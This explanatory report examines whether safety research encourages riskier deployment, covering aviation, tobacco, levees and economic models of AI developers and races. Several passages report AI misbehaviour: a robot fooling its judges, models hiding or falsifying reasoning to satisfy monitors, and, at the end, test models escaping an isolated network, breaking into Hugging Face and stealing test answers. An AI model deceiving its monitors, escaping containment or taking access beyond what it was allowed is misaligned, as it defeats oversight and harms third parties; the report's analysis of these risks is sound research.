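# Whether safety research lowers the barriers to deploying risky technologies

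## How safety research could lead to more use

Safety research is work meant to reduce the chance or size of harm from a technology, or to measure that harm in order to reduce it. Examples include crash-testing cars, estimating how often a nuclear reactor might melt down, and training a chatbot to refuse requests for help with a weapon. Danger is one reason people avoid a technology, and research that reduces the danger weakens that reason. If use then grows enough, the safer technology can do more total harm than the more dangerous version did.

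People have raised this concern about nuclear power, solar geoengineering and AI. Governments and utilities could use engineers' estimates of the chance of reactor accidents to argue for building more reactors. Solar geoengineering is a proposal to cool the Earth by reflecting some sunlight away from it, and research into less harmful particles for doing this might make a government more willing to try it. Researchers concerned with AI safety helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a way of training an AI model towards the answers people prefer, which also made chatbots easier to sell.

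Deployment means putting a technology to real use, as opposed to studying or testing it. A barrier to deployment is anything that limits use, including danger, cost, unreliability, law, liability, public opposition or a developer's own rule about what it will release. Risk per use is the expected harm from one unit of use, such as one reactor running for a year, one journey or one released AI model. Expected harm is the sum of the possible harms, each weighted by its probability. Total risk is risk per use multiplied by the amount of use.

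Public health researchers have long had to distinguish how toxic a product is from how widely people use it. *Why public health people are more worried than excited over e-cigarettes* argues that a product's effect on a population depends on both, so a product much less harmful than cigarettes could still damage public health. The National Academies' *Principles of Harm Reduction*, a chapter on tobacco policy, further divides the amount of use into the number of users and how much each of them uses.

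### Five routes from safer to more used

Safety research most plainly leads to more use when a law, a licence condition or a company's promise forbids some use until the technology meets a safety standard, and the research helps it meet that standard. For example, US regulations barred airliners with two engines from routes that took them more than 60 minutes' flying time from a suitable airport, because both engines might fail. DeSantis (2013), in *Engines Turn or Passengers Swim*, describes how the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) loosened the rule. From 1985 an approved airline could fly up to 120 minutes from an airport if, among other conditions, its type of engine shut down in flight no more than 0.05 times per 1,000 hours. At the end of 1988 the FAA allowed 180 minutes for engines with a rate of 0.02 or less. The head of the FAA had at first opposed any such change, but reportedly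 dropped that opposition after Boeing added back-up electrical power and fire suppression in the cargo hold.

By April 1992, flights under the new rules made up one in three North Atlantic crossings. Passengers had not objected to two engines, and many did not know how many their plane had, so it was the old rule that had held use back. In 2013, DeSantis judged that no flight under the new rules had been lost to a danger they covered.

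A safety fix can also make a product better. Engines that shut down less often in flight are cheaper to run as well as safer. At an industry seminar in the early 1990s, airline staff put the average cost of one in-flight shutdown at $850,000, when an aircraft earned perhaps $639,000 in profit in a year. United Airlines later applied the stricter maintenance to its 747s, which the 60-minute rule did not cover. Lower costs give an airline a reason to fly more even when regulations don't change and passengers aren't thinking about danger, though the savings alone don't determine how much more it will fly.

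Reassurance can increase use by changing what the public or a regulator believes about a risk. As the National Academies point out, someone who thinks a habit has become less dangerous may be more likely to start it, less likely to give it up and more likely to go back to it. The University at Buffalo's *Tobacco control strategies need a refresh, researchers say* (2016) recounts the push in 1964 towards low-tar or "light" cigarettes, when public health officials thought that less tar would mean less lung cancer. Sales boomed, but the cigarettes turned out to be no less harmful, so there was no safety gain to offset the harm to smokers who switched instead of quitting.

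Risk compensation means using a technology more, or more dangerously, because it has become safer. A driver with better brakes may take corners faster. Autier, Doré and colleagues (2000), in *Sunscreen use and intentional exposure to ultraviolet A and B radiation*, gave young French and Belgian holidaymakers a sunscreen of either factor 10 or factor 30, without telling them which. Among the 58 who sunbathed, those with factor 30 did so for a median of 3.0 hours a day, 25% longer than the 2.4 hours for those with factor 10. Sunburn was about equally common in both groups. The trial was small and the difference in hours was not quite statistically significant (P = 0.054), though an earlier trial by the same team had found a similar result.

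Nobody in the trial knew which cream they had, so the label cannot have reassured them. Presumably they stayed out longer because their skin was not yet burning. This fits an observation by Evans (1991), quoted by the National Academies, that researchers have measured no change in driving when a car's safety measure is largely invisible to the driver. Developers can also compensate for better safeguards by releasing a more powerful system, a choice that economists have modelled.

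The slowest way safety research could lead to more use is by preventing accidents. Accidents create pressure for restraint, so a technology that has fewer of them faces less of that pressure, even if no one declares it safe. Levees, for example, keep out the ordinary floods that would remind people of the risk. Ding, Lin and colleagues (2023) describe in *Quantifying the interplay between levee construction and urban expansion within the floodplains* how the resulting sense of security can encourage building and leave people less prepared for the rare, very large flood. Georgic and Klaiber (2022) estimate in *A Flood of Construction* that new levees in the United States raised the rate of house building by more than 50% compared with areas that had no levee. Some of that building may be sensible, since the land does flood less often, but a flood too big for the levee will now reach more houses.

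### How much extra use cancels a safety gain

If research cuts risk per use by a fraction *f* and use then grows to *g* times what it was, total risk becomes (1 − *f*) × *g* times its old level. Total risk therefore rises only if *g* is greater than 1/(1 − *f*).

| Cut in risk per use | Growth in use that cancels it |
|---|---|
| 5% | 1.05 times |
| 20% | 1.25 times |
| 50% | 2 times |
| 90% | 10 times |
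| 99% | 100 times |

Writers on tobacco call the point at which wider use cancels out a reduction in risk the risk/use equilibrium. *Ethical considerations of e-cigarette use for tobacco harm reduction* shows it as a curve and gives the example of a product that kills all of its 100 users. A new version that is 90% less dangerous would also kill 100 people if 1,000 people used it.

By this reasoning, increased use could easily cancel out a small safety gain but is very unlikely to cancel out a large one. The research most likely to backfire is therefore work that makes a technology only slightly safer, but enough to satisfy a regulation or reassure the public.

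If a safer product carries a share *x* of the old risk, it takes (1 − *x*)/*x* newcomers to offset the benefit from one existing user who switches to it. *Debunking the claim that abstinence is usually healthier for smokers* calculates that, for low-risk tobacco, it takes 99 newcomers to offset one smoker who switches if the product has 1% of the risk of smoking, and 19 if it has 5%. For snus, a moist oral tobacco, *Relative Risk Perceptions between Snus and Cigarettes in a Snus-Prevalent Society* cites a modelling study in which 14 to 25 ex-smokers would have to take it up to offset one smoker who switched. The formula gives roughly the same range for a product with 4% to 7% of the risk of smoking.

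Only growth that the research caused belongs in *g*. Suppose use of a technology grows from 100 units to 180 while research cuts risk per use by 20%. If use would have reached 160 anyway, the research added 20 units of use, or 12.5%. Counting the original risk per unit as 1, it also lowered total risk by a tenth, from 160 to 144 (180 × 0.8). Comparing 144 with the original total of 100 would make it look as though the research had increased total risk.

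The fraction *f* has to be the reduction in risk that remains after people change their behaviour. Engineers tend to overestimate the benefit of safety devices because they leave out that change, according to the National Academies. The formula doesn't work for a technology that has not been used at all because it is too dangerous. Its total risk starts at zero, so any deployment raises it, however large *f* is, and the only question is whether the benefits are worth the new risk.

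A safety measure might also increase the expected harm from accidents, even if it makes a disaster less likely, by delaying the disaster until the technology is more powerful and can do more damage. Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne (2024), in *AI Safety*, use this possibility to argue against AI safety measures. They picture a rock climber who is certain to fall. Chalk for her hands would help her climb higher, so she would fall further, and it would be better to refuse it. They then assume that AI is certain to have a serious failure, and suggest an event that kills at least 10,000 people as the threshold. The more powerful AI is at its first failure, the worse one should expect the outcome to be. Safety measures raise the power AI is likely to have reached by then, so they make the expected outcome worse. They present this argument as a puzzle and ask which premise a defender of AI safety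 would reject.

If failure is certain, safety research cannot make it less likely, so any increase in the size of the failure is a loss. Someone who thinks safety research might prevent the failure altogether will reject this premise. Cappelen and colleagues answer that safety always depends on fallible people and devices, and that near-perfect safety gets harder and harder to reach, while doing damage takes no precision. Those are reasons to doubt that anyone can hold off failure forever, but they do not make it certain. If there is a fair chance of avoiding failure, the conclusion depends on numbers that nobody has. Some safety research also limits the damage from a failure without postponing it.

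### Why more use is not in itself a loss

Total risk measures only harm, but people use technologies for their benefits. The National Academies note that even speeding saves time. The first airliner to fly under the FAA's looser rule, from Boston to Paris in February 1985, burned about 10,000 pounds of fuel an hour, 7,000 less than the three-engine aircraft that usually flew the route. Cappelen and colleagues acknowledge that maintenance checklists may have contributed to larger aircraft and so to worse crashes, but they still think mass air travel is well worth the risk.

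Extra use may also displace something worse. A smoker who switches to e-cigarettes adds to e-cigarette use but most probably suffers less harm, while someone who takes them up and would never have smoked suffers more. *Why public health people are more worried than excited over e-cigarettes* also counts other groups among those harmed, including smokers who meant to quit but switched instead and people who keep using both products. *Harm Reduction*, an economic working paper, uses theories of addiction to model what happens when a less harmful substitute comes on the market. It examines the fear that the substitute will attract people who would have abstained, and that some of them will move on to the original drug. Judging whether a rise in use is harmful therefore requires knowing what the new users would otherwise have done.

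### Which evidence bears on which route

If a licence or company policy sets a safety condition, and use begins soon after someone meets it, the wording and dates are good evidence that meeting the condition led to the use, though they cannot show whether the rule would have been relaxed anyway. For a safety fix that improves the product, useful evidence includes costs, prices and sales, preferably from somewhere the rule did not apply, as with United's 747s. Researchers can measure reassurance directly through surveys and experiments, by telling some people about a safety improvement and not others. However, what people say they would accept is an uncertain guide to what they go on to use.

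Risk compensation appears in trials like the one with sunscreen. It also appears in accident records, where the harm after a safety improvement can be compared with the harm engineers had predicted. Formal models can show the direction of the effect under stated assumptions, but not its size in the real world.

The effect of fewer visible accidents is the hardest to measure, because it may take decades to appear and much else changes in the meantime. Ding and colleagues studied thousands of US levee systems using about 70 years of land-use records. After a levee was built, towns grew faster in some counties and more slowly in others. The team had to compare the protected land with its surroundings to see that building had sped up more behind the levees. The effect later reversed, possibly because of US floodplain laws and regulations.

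## When one developer responds to safer technology by taking more risk

A developer might respond to safety research by taking so much more risk that a catastrophe becomes more likely, even if it understands the danger perfectly and no rival is pressuring it. *Notes on risk compensation* (Trammell 2024) demonstrates this with an economic model of a single AI company whose product might kill everyone. The same algebra applies to anyone deploying something that could go badly wrong, though races between several developers require more complicated models.

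### The developer's choice

In the model, people outside the company first do some amount of safety work, *S*. The company then chooses *C*, which stands for how capable its AI is, how widely it deploys that AI, or both. The AI either causes the catastrophe at once or turns out to be safe. The probability that it is safe, which Trammell calls the probability of survival, is

*P* = e^(−*C*/*S*)

where e is about 2.718. If *C* is zero, survival is certain. As *C* rises, survival becomes less likely, but it falls more slowly when there has been more safety work. If *C* is half of *S*, the chance of survival is about 61%, and if *C* equals *S* it is about 37%.

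Trammell measures *C* in units of value to the developer. Setting *C* to zero means stopping at the most capable AI that carries no risk of catastrophe, not necessarily having no AI at all. The developer values that outcome at *k*, on a scale where catastrophe is worth zero. If it goes further and survives, it gets *C* + *k*. Its expected value is therefore *P* × (*C* + *k*), and it chooses *C* to maximize this.

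Raising *C* slightly increases what the developer stands to enjoy by a proportion of 1/(*C* + *k*) per unit, and cuts the chance of surviving to enjoy it by a proportion of 1/*S*. The developer keeps going until these are equal, which happens when *C* + *k* = *S*, or *C* = *S* − *k*. If *S* is no bigger than *k*, even the first small step costs more than it gains, so the developer stays at zero. Putting the best choice back into the formula for survival gives, for any *S* above *k*,

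*P* = e^(−(1 − *k*/*S*))

When *k* is positive, the chance of survival falls as *S* grows. Suppose *k* is 1. With *S* at 1, the developer deploys nothing risky and everyone survives. With *S* at 2, it chooses a *C* of 1 and the chance of survival is 61%. With *S* at 4, it chooses a *C* of 3 and the chance falls to 47%. Doubling *S* from 2 to 4 roughly halves the risk from each unit of capability, but the developer triples capability, when doubling it would have been enough to cancel the gain.

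The developer's expected value rises at each step, from 1 to 1.2 and then to 1.9, because the larger prize more than makes up for the lower chance of surviving to collect it. Unlike the rock climber Cappelen and colleagues imagine, this developer is not certain to fail.

The result depends on *k* being positive, meaning that the developer prefers going without the risky technology to suffering the catastrophe. Trammell takes this to be the usual case. If *k* is zero, the developer has nothing to lose by trying, so it sets *C* equal to *S*, and the chance of survival stays at 37% however much safety work anyone does. A company that will go bankrupt unless it releases its product might be close to this position. If *k* is negative, the developer thinks going without is worse than the catastrophe, and safety work does help. With *k* at −1, the chance of survival rises from 14% when *S* is 1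 to 29% when *S* is 4, because the developer was already taking enormous risks and raises *C* less than in proportion to *S*.

If the developer fixes *C* first and outsiders add safety work afterwards, survival can only become more likely. Trammell expects reality to lie between this order and the reverse, with developers responding after a delay. For the developer with *k* at 1, raising *S* from 2 to 4 increases the chance of survival from 61% to 78% before the developer reacts. The chance drops to 47% only once the developer has raised *C* from 1 to 3, so someone who checks soon after the research comes out would see only the improvement.

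### What changes when capability has a limit

So far, *C* has had no upper limit. In practice, extra capability costs money, and beyond some point a developer would not want more even if there were no danger. The table shows the results for *k* = 1, first with no limit on *C* and then for a developer who has no use for a *C* above 3.

| Safety work (*S*) | *C* chosen, no limit | Chance of survival | *C* chosen, limit of 3 | Chance of survival |
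|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 100% | 0 | 100% |
| 2 | 1 | 61% | 1 | 61% |
| 4 | 3 | 47% | 3 | 47% |
| 8 | 7 | 42% | 3 | 69% |
| 30 | 29 | 38% | 3 | 90% |

With the limit, safety work at first makes survival less likely. Once the developer is using all the capability it wants, further safety work makes that capability less dangerous, and survival becomes more likely. Trammell expects this U-shape to be typical and thinks aviation followed it. Even when *S* is 30, survival is less likely than with no deployment, when it was certain.

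How far a developer is from its limit therefore matters a great deal. Trammell illustrates this with heroin, which causes fewer deaths than alcohol, presumably because its danger puts most people off. He thinks that if heroin became exactly as safe as alcohol, more people would eventually use it than now drink, and it would kill more people than alcohol does. This thought experiment isn't a forecast from data, but it describes a case where people use far less of something than they would if it were safe.

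Trammell doubts that real developers ignore safety completely once they reach a fixed limit, as the table suggests they do. Near the limit, a little more capability is worth almost nothing, so a developer would probably stop slightly short of the limit and move closer as the technology became safer. He still expects the offset there to be small.

### Safety work as a discount on capability

Trammell also compares the developer to a shopper buying carrots (capability) and potatoes (survival). If the government pays for better carrot farming, carrots get cheaper, and the shopper will probably buy at least as many as before. A shopper who finds the two vegetables much the same will switch to carrots and buy fewer potatoes, but one who likes a stew with a fixed ratio of the two will spend part of the savings on potatoes.

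The developer gains capability by giving up some chance of survival. When *S* doubles, it can have twice the capability at the same risk, so each unit of capability requires giving up half as much survival. If *k* is zero, capability and survival are each worthless without the other, and the developer uses the whole safety improvement to gain capability, leaving its chance of survival unchanged. If *k* is positive, survival is worth something even without capability, so the developer can partly substitute one for the other. As *S* rises, it then adds so much capability that its chance of survival falls.

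Some of this would hold under other formulas for survival. Safety work cannot improve the odds at a *C* of zero, where survival is already certain, so it can help only at higher levels, which tends to make those levels more attractive. A commenter on the post pointed out that some useful AI poses no threat of catastrophe, and asked whether the answer would change if risk started out flat. Trammell replied with *P* = 1 − *C*²/*S*, under which small amounts of capability are almost harmless. With *k* at zero, the developer still keeps survival fixed, this time at two-thirds. With *k* at 1, safety work still backfires, but much less severely. Raising *S* from 5 to 16 leads the developer to double *C* from 1 to 2, and survival falls from 80% to 75%.

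### The dangerous valley

The developer accepts the lower chance of survival knowingly, so from its own point of view the gamble is not a mistake. But other people share the danger, and they may have more to lose or less to gain. *Safeguarding the safeguards* (Guest, Aird and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2023) calls the resulting problem the dangerous valley. The paper defines alignment as how far an AI system acts as its developer intended. Even a selfish developer will not deploy a very badly aligned system, because the catastrophe would harm the developer too. A very well aligned system is unlikely to cause a catastrophe by accident or through misuse by its customers. In between, a system can be safe enough for the developer to benefit from deploying it but still too dangerous for society to benefit.

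Trammell's model can give a rough idea of how wide the valley might be. Suppose the developer's *k* stays at 1 and the limit on *C* stays at 3, and the public would gain as much from the AI as the developer but values going without it at 10. When *S* is 4, the public's expected value is 0.47 × 13, or about 6.1, which is less than the 10 it has without deployment. Deployment makes the public better off only when *S* is above about 11.4, but the developer starts deploying as soon as *S* passes 1. Research that raised *S* from 1 to 8 would therefore make the public worse off, although raising it to 30 would make the public better off.

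Because the danger comes from stopping halfway, Guest and colleagues look for ways to keep developers from deploying in the valley. A government, whose interests may be closer to the public's than a developer's are, could require a licence to deploy a risky model. Developers could agree to share profits above some very high level, which would reduce their reward for taking risks that affect everyone. Strong security would make it harder for a reckless group to steal a model and deploy it. Guest and colleagues also note that the valley can begin before deployment, because a model that is capable enough might be dangerous while its developer is still training it.

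Another reader of Trammell's post doubted that AI companies and safety researchers want such different things. The reader argued that many safety researchers also hope for great benefits from AI, and that AI might reduce other threats to humanity, so even people who care about the distant future should accept some risk. The two groups would then mostly disagree about how big the danger is. Trammell agreed that this could be the larger difference, but he still thought preferences mattered, since someone who cares mainly about the next few decades has less reason to be cautious than someone who cares about all future generations. He added that a disagreement about how much safety work achieves changes how developers respond to it, while a disagreement about the size of the risk need not.

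### When the developer misjudges the safety work

Suppose a developer always believes that people have done twice as much safety work as they have. It then chooses *C* = 2*S* − *k*. With *k* at 1 and no limit on *C*, its chance of survival is 22% when *S* is 2 and 17% when *S* is 4, compared with 61% and 47% for a developer who judges correctly. The overconfident developer is in much more danger, but the extra safety work lowers the chance of survival for both.

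A safety advance can do more damage if the developer overrates it. Suppose *S* is 2 and a new technique raises it to only 2.2, but the developer thinks it has reached 4. The developer then increases *C* from 1 to 3, and the chance of survival drops from 61% to 26%. If the developer had judged the technique correctly, the chance would have dropped only to 58%. Underrating an advance helps, because if the technique raised *S* to 4 and the developer thought it had reached only 2.2, the chance of survival would rise to 74%.

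Guest and colleagues describe several ways in which people could overrate safety work on AI. A technique may make a system look aligned when it isn't. They cite a robot that was supposed to grasp an object but instead put its hand between the object and the camera, which fooled the people judging it. Safeguards against misuse may also seem sufficient until users find ways around them. A developer may also do safety work mainly to improve its reputation.

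A technique can also work well on current systems and fail on more capable ones. Guest and colleagues give the example of Microsoft's Bing chatbot, also known as Sydney, whose strange and hostile replies were widely noticed in early 2023. Microsoft could apparently have used RLHF to make it behave better. Guest and colleagues suggest that the world may have benefited because it did not, since the episode did little harm and made more people aware of the alignment problem, while a better-behaved chatbot might have given people false comfort about later systems. This is speculation about what people would otherwise have believed, but it clearly illustrates how making a current system safer could make people less cautious about future ones.

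Guest and colleagues recommend that outside auditors assess high-risk systems and that researchers state whether they expect a technique to keep working as AI gets more capable. They also want developers to remain able to withdraw a model, for example by letting customers use it over the internet without giving them a copy. In 2023 they described AI systems that deliberately deceive their overseers as hypothetical. Mills (2026) reports in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* that by November 2026 researchers had seen the most advanced internal models hide their reasoning or write a misleading version of it to satisfy human monitors. Such behaviour would make it easier to overestimate how well safety work has succeeded.

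### Whether anyone is holding back

A commenter objected that, however well developers judge the risk, safety research can lead them to take more of it only if danger is currently holding them back. The commenter saw little such restraint in 2024 and thought there might never be much. In the table's terms, a developer already using all the capability it wants is in the range where more safety work simply makes survival more likely.

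The reader also thought that safety work could help even if developers were holding back. The greatest danger then would be a developer who saw less risk than everyone else and went ahead. Research that helps people agree on how dangerous AI is would make such an outlier less likely.

Trammell largely accepted the first point and added a note to the post saying it wasn't obvious whether risk compensation mattered much for AI. He guessed that developers were showing little restraint so far because their systems were neither very capable nor very dangerous. He expected this might change once AI offered enormous benefits along with large risks.

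Rohin Shah, a co-author of Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, made a related argument in the comments on that post. He said that if risk compensation were usually so strong, most safety work in other fields would have done more harm than good, which he thought clearly wrong. He also doubted that stopping all work on building safe AI would slow capabilities growth much. The person he was debating replied that people can build AI without understanding it, which is unusual, so a new technique may reduce the risk they perceive far more than the real risk. That is a reason to expect misjudgement, but misjudgement leads to more risk-taking only if decision-makers' caution depends on how much risk they perceive.

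There is now better evidence that some developers are holding back. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), several companies released new models in 2025 with extra filters against questions about weapons, so concern about danger affected how they released a model more than whether they did. In April 2026, the AI company Anthropic decided not to make its Claude Mythos Preview model generally available because it was much more capable than earlier models. Less than three months later, the company released a model of the same class to the public with safeguards against misuse, as Axios reported in *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026).

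More than two dozen people familiar with the internal debates told Mills that Anthropic and OpenAI had unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones and were struggling to make them safe enough to release. OpenAI said it had adopted safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said it might slow down or hold back even if doing so harmed its own interests.

Trammell's condition therefore seems to hold for public release by at least these two companies, so safety work that solved their problems could lead them to release much more powerful AI. They seem to show less restraint in developing capabilities. Anthropic mentioned delaying part of the training of a recent model to improve security, but people at both companies were still debating whether to train new models at all. *C* in the model covers both capability and deployment, and a company can restrain one without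 the other. As Anthropic's spokesperson pointed out, keeping a model inside the company does not make it safe.

Restraint might also grow as people become richer. The later paper *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2025) models a planner who can give up consumption to reduce the risk of catastrophe. Technological progress makes extra consumption less valuable and survival more valuable, so the planner spends a growing share on safety, and risk can rise for a time and then fall. The 2024 model leaves this out by keeping *k* fixed. If *S* is 4 and *k* rises from 1 to 3, the developer cuts *C* from 3 to 1 and the chance of survival rises from 47% to 78%. However, the planner follows the best possible policy, and a company or government may do much worse. Trammell and Aschenbrenner also find that when the danger comes from the act of developing new technology, faster progress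 can raise or lower the total risk.

### Safety work that developers are less likely to offset

Trammell thinks risk compensation usually cancels only part of a safety gain, because developers take time to respond and many are already close to the capability they want. He suggests that people choosing what to work on look for areas where a developer would need a long time to build or deploy something more dangerous in response, since the world benefits from the safety work in the meantime.

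He also favours making medium-capability systems safer if developers were going to deploy them anyway, without making it equally safe to deploy the more powerful systems they are holding back. Suppose *S* = 2, *k* = 1 and the developer has chosen *C* = 1. A measure that raised the chance of survival from 61% to 90% at that level, but did nothing for any higher level, would give the developer no reason to go further, so the whole gain would remain. But Trammell also notes a reason to do the opposite, which is that companies may already be putting a lot of effort into the systems they are about to release, so outside work on those systems may just replace what the companies would have done themselves.

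The developer's alternatives also matter. Work that mainly makes capability cheaper is less likely to backfire with a developer who has a low *k*, since that developer was already less inclined to hold back. Trammell also prefers work that achieves more than developers think it does. Keeping the work secret is rarely a practical way to do this, because developers usually have to know about a safety technique to use it. One reader suggested the more practical step of telling people when a safety measure has achieved less than they believe.

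Some ways of reducing risk don't encourage a developer to add capability. A government could require safety work and also limit *C*. With *S* at 4 and *k* at 1, limiting *C* to 1 by law would give a 78% chance of survival, compared with 47% if the developer could choose *C* freely. Testing a model and publishing evidence that it is more dangerous than its developer thinks could also make the developer more cautious. Trammell warns that such measures might also backfire, for different reasons.

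## How competition changes the effect of safety research

The single developer in Trammell's model gave up some safety only to get a more valuable product. A developer with a rival has another reason to take risks, because waiting may let the rival win. When one side uses something riskier, it also puts pressure on the other to take more risk, so a safety advance can make both sides less cautious.

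### A race between two states

*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022, preliminary draft) models two states that each want to be first to use a new technology, such as an AI weapon. In each round, each state has a fixed chance of moving up one level of knowledge, up to a third level at which the technology works perfectly and safely. Before reaching that level, a state can wait or use the most capable version it knows how to build. At the second level, it can also choose a less capable version that it understands better. The more capable version gives a state a better chance of winning but also raises the chance of a disaster, which would hurt both sides.

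The winner gets 0 and the loser gets −*e*, while a disaster gives both states −1. The number *e* measures the enmity between the two states, or how bad each would find the other's victory. It lies between 0 and 1, so losing is never as bad as a disaster.

In one example, *e* is 0.3 and one state is a level ahead. If the most capable version has less than about a 17% chance of causing a disaster each time a state uses it, both states use it throughout the race. Between about 17% and 20%, they can settle on not using it unless the state behind catches up. Above 20%, both wait, and if the state behind catches up, they use the safer version. Research that lowers the risk per use from just above 20% to just below it therefore makes a disaster more likely overall. Once the risk per use is below 17%, reducing it further makes a disaster less likely, because both states already use the most capable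 version throughout the race.

A simpler race, with numbers invented for this report, shows why enmity matters. Two rivals each choose a bold or a cautious version. If they choose differently, the bold one wins, and if they choose the same, each has an even chance of winning. The winner then deploys its version, which might cause a disaster for both. The cautious version has a 2% chance of causing one.

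If both rivals are cautious, each has a 2% chance of suffering a disaster and a 49% chance of losing, so its expected loss is 0.02 + 0.49*e*. A rival that switches to the bold version is sure to win, so its expected loss is the chance that the bold version causes a disaster. Switching reduces its expected loss if that chance is below 16.7% when *e* is 0.3, or below 31.4% when *e* is 0.6.

| Chance that the bold version causes a disaster | Total risk, mild rivals (*e* = 0.3) | Total risk, bitter rivals (*e* = 0.6) |
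|---|---|---|
| 40% | 2% | 2% |
| 25% | 2% | 25% |
| 15% | 15% | 15% |
| 5% | 5% | 5% |
| 1% | 1% | 1% |

Reducing the bold version's risk from 25% to 15% raises total risk from 2% to 15% between mild rivals, because they switch to it from the cautious version. Between bitter rivals, who have already abandoned the cautious version, it lowers total risk from 25% to 15%. Bitter rivals therefore need less safety research before further research starts to help. They are still never safer than mild rivals, which is consistent with Stafford and colleagues' finding that more enmity never lowers the risk.

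The table assumes that the rivals stay cautious whenever neither would gain by being bold alone. But if each expects the other to be bold, both may be bold even when the chance of disaster is 40%. Stafford and colleagues likewise report the least dangerous outcome that their two states could settle on, so a real race might be more dangerous.

They prove their result only under certain conditions, though their calculations suggest that it holds more widely, including with more than two racers. The model also fixes how fast knowledge grows, so it leaves out any effect of safety research on the pace of the race.

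According to the Centre for the Governance of AI's summary of *Safety Not Guaranteed*, the warning applies only to competitors who are not already deploying the riskiest technologies. In such cases, Stafford and colleagues suggest that researchers might wait to share a safety advance until it reduces the danger substantially. Researchers could also make a less powerful version of the technology safer, so that states choose it instead.

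Modeling Cooperation, a group that worked with Trager on an interactive version of a related model, thinks a safety advance is highly unlikely to increase total risk in practice. In that model, an advance increases risk only if it works at every level of performance and a particular formula determines who wins. The group is mainly concerned that competition could cancel the entire safety gain, leaving AI systems as risky as before.

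### How much of a safety gain a race uses up

Gan (2026) tries to quantify this in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*. The model follows three AI companies from the point where AI automates machine learning engineering to the point where it surpasses human scientists in every field. Each company chooses how much of its computing power to devote to making AI more capable. A catastrophe at any of them would ruin all three, but each considers only its own share of the harm, and reaching the second point early improves its chance of winning a commercial prize.

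In the main example, the companies spend half their computing power on capability research and take 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. If safety research became 25% more productive and the companies kept the same speed, that chance would fall to 63%. But an extra month of delay now removes slightly less danger, so the companies raise the share for capability research to 61%, and the chance falls only to 66%. Racing cancels about a quarter of the gain in this example, and as much as a third for the larger improvements that Gan tests.

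The safety research still helps, which fits the pattern among bitter rivals, since these companies are already taking enormous risks. But racing does far more damage than losing part of the safety gain. If the three companies followed a common rule that maximized their joint payoff, they would take 69 months and the chance of catastrophe would be 6%.

These numbers describe a scenario and are not a forecast. Gan takes the 75% chance of catastrophe from an example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and sets the strength of the contest so that the companies spend half their computing power on capability research. If the starting chance is 25% instead, the gap between racing and the common rule shrinks from 69 percentage points to 21. The model also leaves out income from customers during the race and assumes that each company picks one research share and keeps to it.

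Whether outside help, such as cheaper computing power, makes an AI race safer can depend on how the cost of safety changes as AI improves. In *Compute pricing and the AI safety tax*, Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023) assume that competitors divide their spending between safety, which makes a disaster less likely, and performance, which helps them win. If the competitors are identical, cheaper computing power makes them safer only when extra spending on both raises safety faster than performance. If safety takes up a growing share of resources as systems improve, cheaper computing power makes the race more dangerous. Research that limited this rise in the cost of safety could therefore change whether cheaper computing power makes the race safer or more dangerous.

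Jensen and colleagues also find that a modest subsidy for a safety-conscious company can backfire, because its rivals may take more risks to keep up. A subsidy large enough to put one company far ahead would make the race safer, but few funders could afford one. The researchers think discounts for companies that pass a safety audit would probably work better than simply changing prices, though they had not yet finished studying that option.

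### When several firms share responsibility for safety

A safety measure can also change how much safety work firms leave to each other. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) models a company that builds a general-purpose AI and a specialist that adapts it for uses such as medicine. They share the revenue, and both can pay to make the product safer. A weak safety standard that applies only to the specialist can make the product less safe, because the builder does less safety work when it knows the specialist will have to meet the standard anyway.

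This example uses made-up numbers in the simplest version of the model. Each unit of safety earns each firm 2, and a firm's cost is the square of the number of units it adds. With no regulation, each firm adds 1 unit, so the product has 2 units of safety and each firm makes a profit of 3. If a regulator then requires the specialist to deliver at least 1.8 units, the builder can add nothing and make a profit of 3.6. The specialist adds all 1.8 units and makes only 0.36, and the product's safety falls from 2 units to 1.8.

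If the regulator instead requires 1.1 units from the builder and 2.2 in the finished product, each firm adds 1.1 and earns 3.19. The product is safer and both firms earn more, because neither can leave the work to the other. Laufer and colleagues find that well-chosen standards on both firms have similar benefits in more complicated versions of the model, where safety and performance both matter.

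Whether safety research backfires depends on how firms compete and bargain. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models one AI provider selling to several competing firms, such as travel agencies that use a chatbot. Accidents cost those firms money, so they are willing to train the model further or pay the provider for a safer one. Competition generally leads them to spend more on safety than would maximize the industry's profit. The provider may spend too little because it doesn't receive the full benefit of its safety work. In Tsoy's model, a minimum safety standard for either the provider or the firms increases safety investment, although a strict one might slow adoption or drive the provider out of the market.

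Tsoy considers only everyday failures such as toxic replies or bad legal advice, and assumes that more safety training does not make the model less useful. Customers have good reason to pay for that kind of safety, but much less reason to pay for protection against a catastrophe that would mostly harm other people.

### Work that firms would have done anyway

*Assessing the impact of safety work needs equilibrium analysis* (2026), a post on a forum for people interested in effective charity, argues that much outside safety work changes little. Safety protects an AI company's brand and helps it avoid lawsuits, so the company will spend on safety until another dollar on it is worth no more to the company than another dollar on capability. If outsiders supply the same safety work for free, the company can do less of its own and perhaps use the savings to develop capabilities faster.

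This argument is most convincing for work that a company was about to do itself. Even then, if the company would have needed another year, the outside work makes products safer during that year. If the provider in Tsoy's model spends too little on safety, outsiders can also make up part of the shortfall. A better technique may also make safety spending more worthwhile, so a company spends more. The post makes an exception for research with little commercial value, such as ambitious attempts to align much more powerful AI, and says it matters that people who care about catastrophic risks do safety work inside companies.

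The post's more controversial argument is about warning signs. Visible failures make companies, governments and the public more aware of danger, which leads to more safety work and regulation. As these make failures rarer, awareness and effort fade. The post compares this to a thermostat. Safety work that prevents small failures might therefore only replace effort that the failures would have prompted, and it might also prevent the large warning that could lead to a treaty.

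The argument relies heavily on an incident in July 2026, when OpenAI was testing how well its models could carry out cyberattacks. OpenAI (2026) says it had switched off safeguards that normally block such behaviour so that it could measure the models' full abilities. The models ran in an isolated network where they could install software through an internal service but could not reach the open internet. They found a previously unknown flaw in that service and moved through OpenAI's research systems to a machine with internet access. They then guessed that Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, might have the test answers, so they broke into its systems and took the answers.

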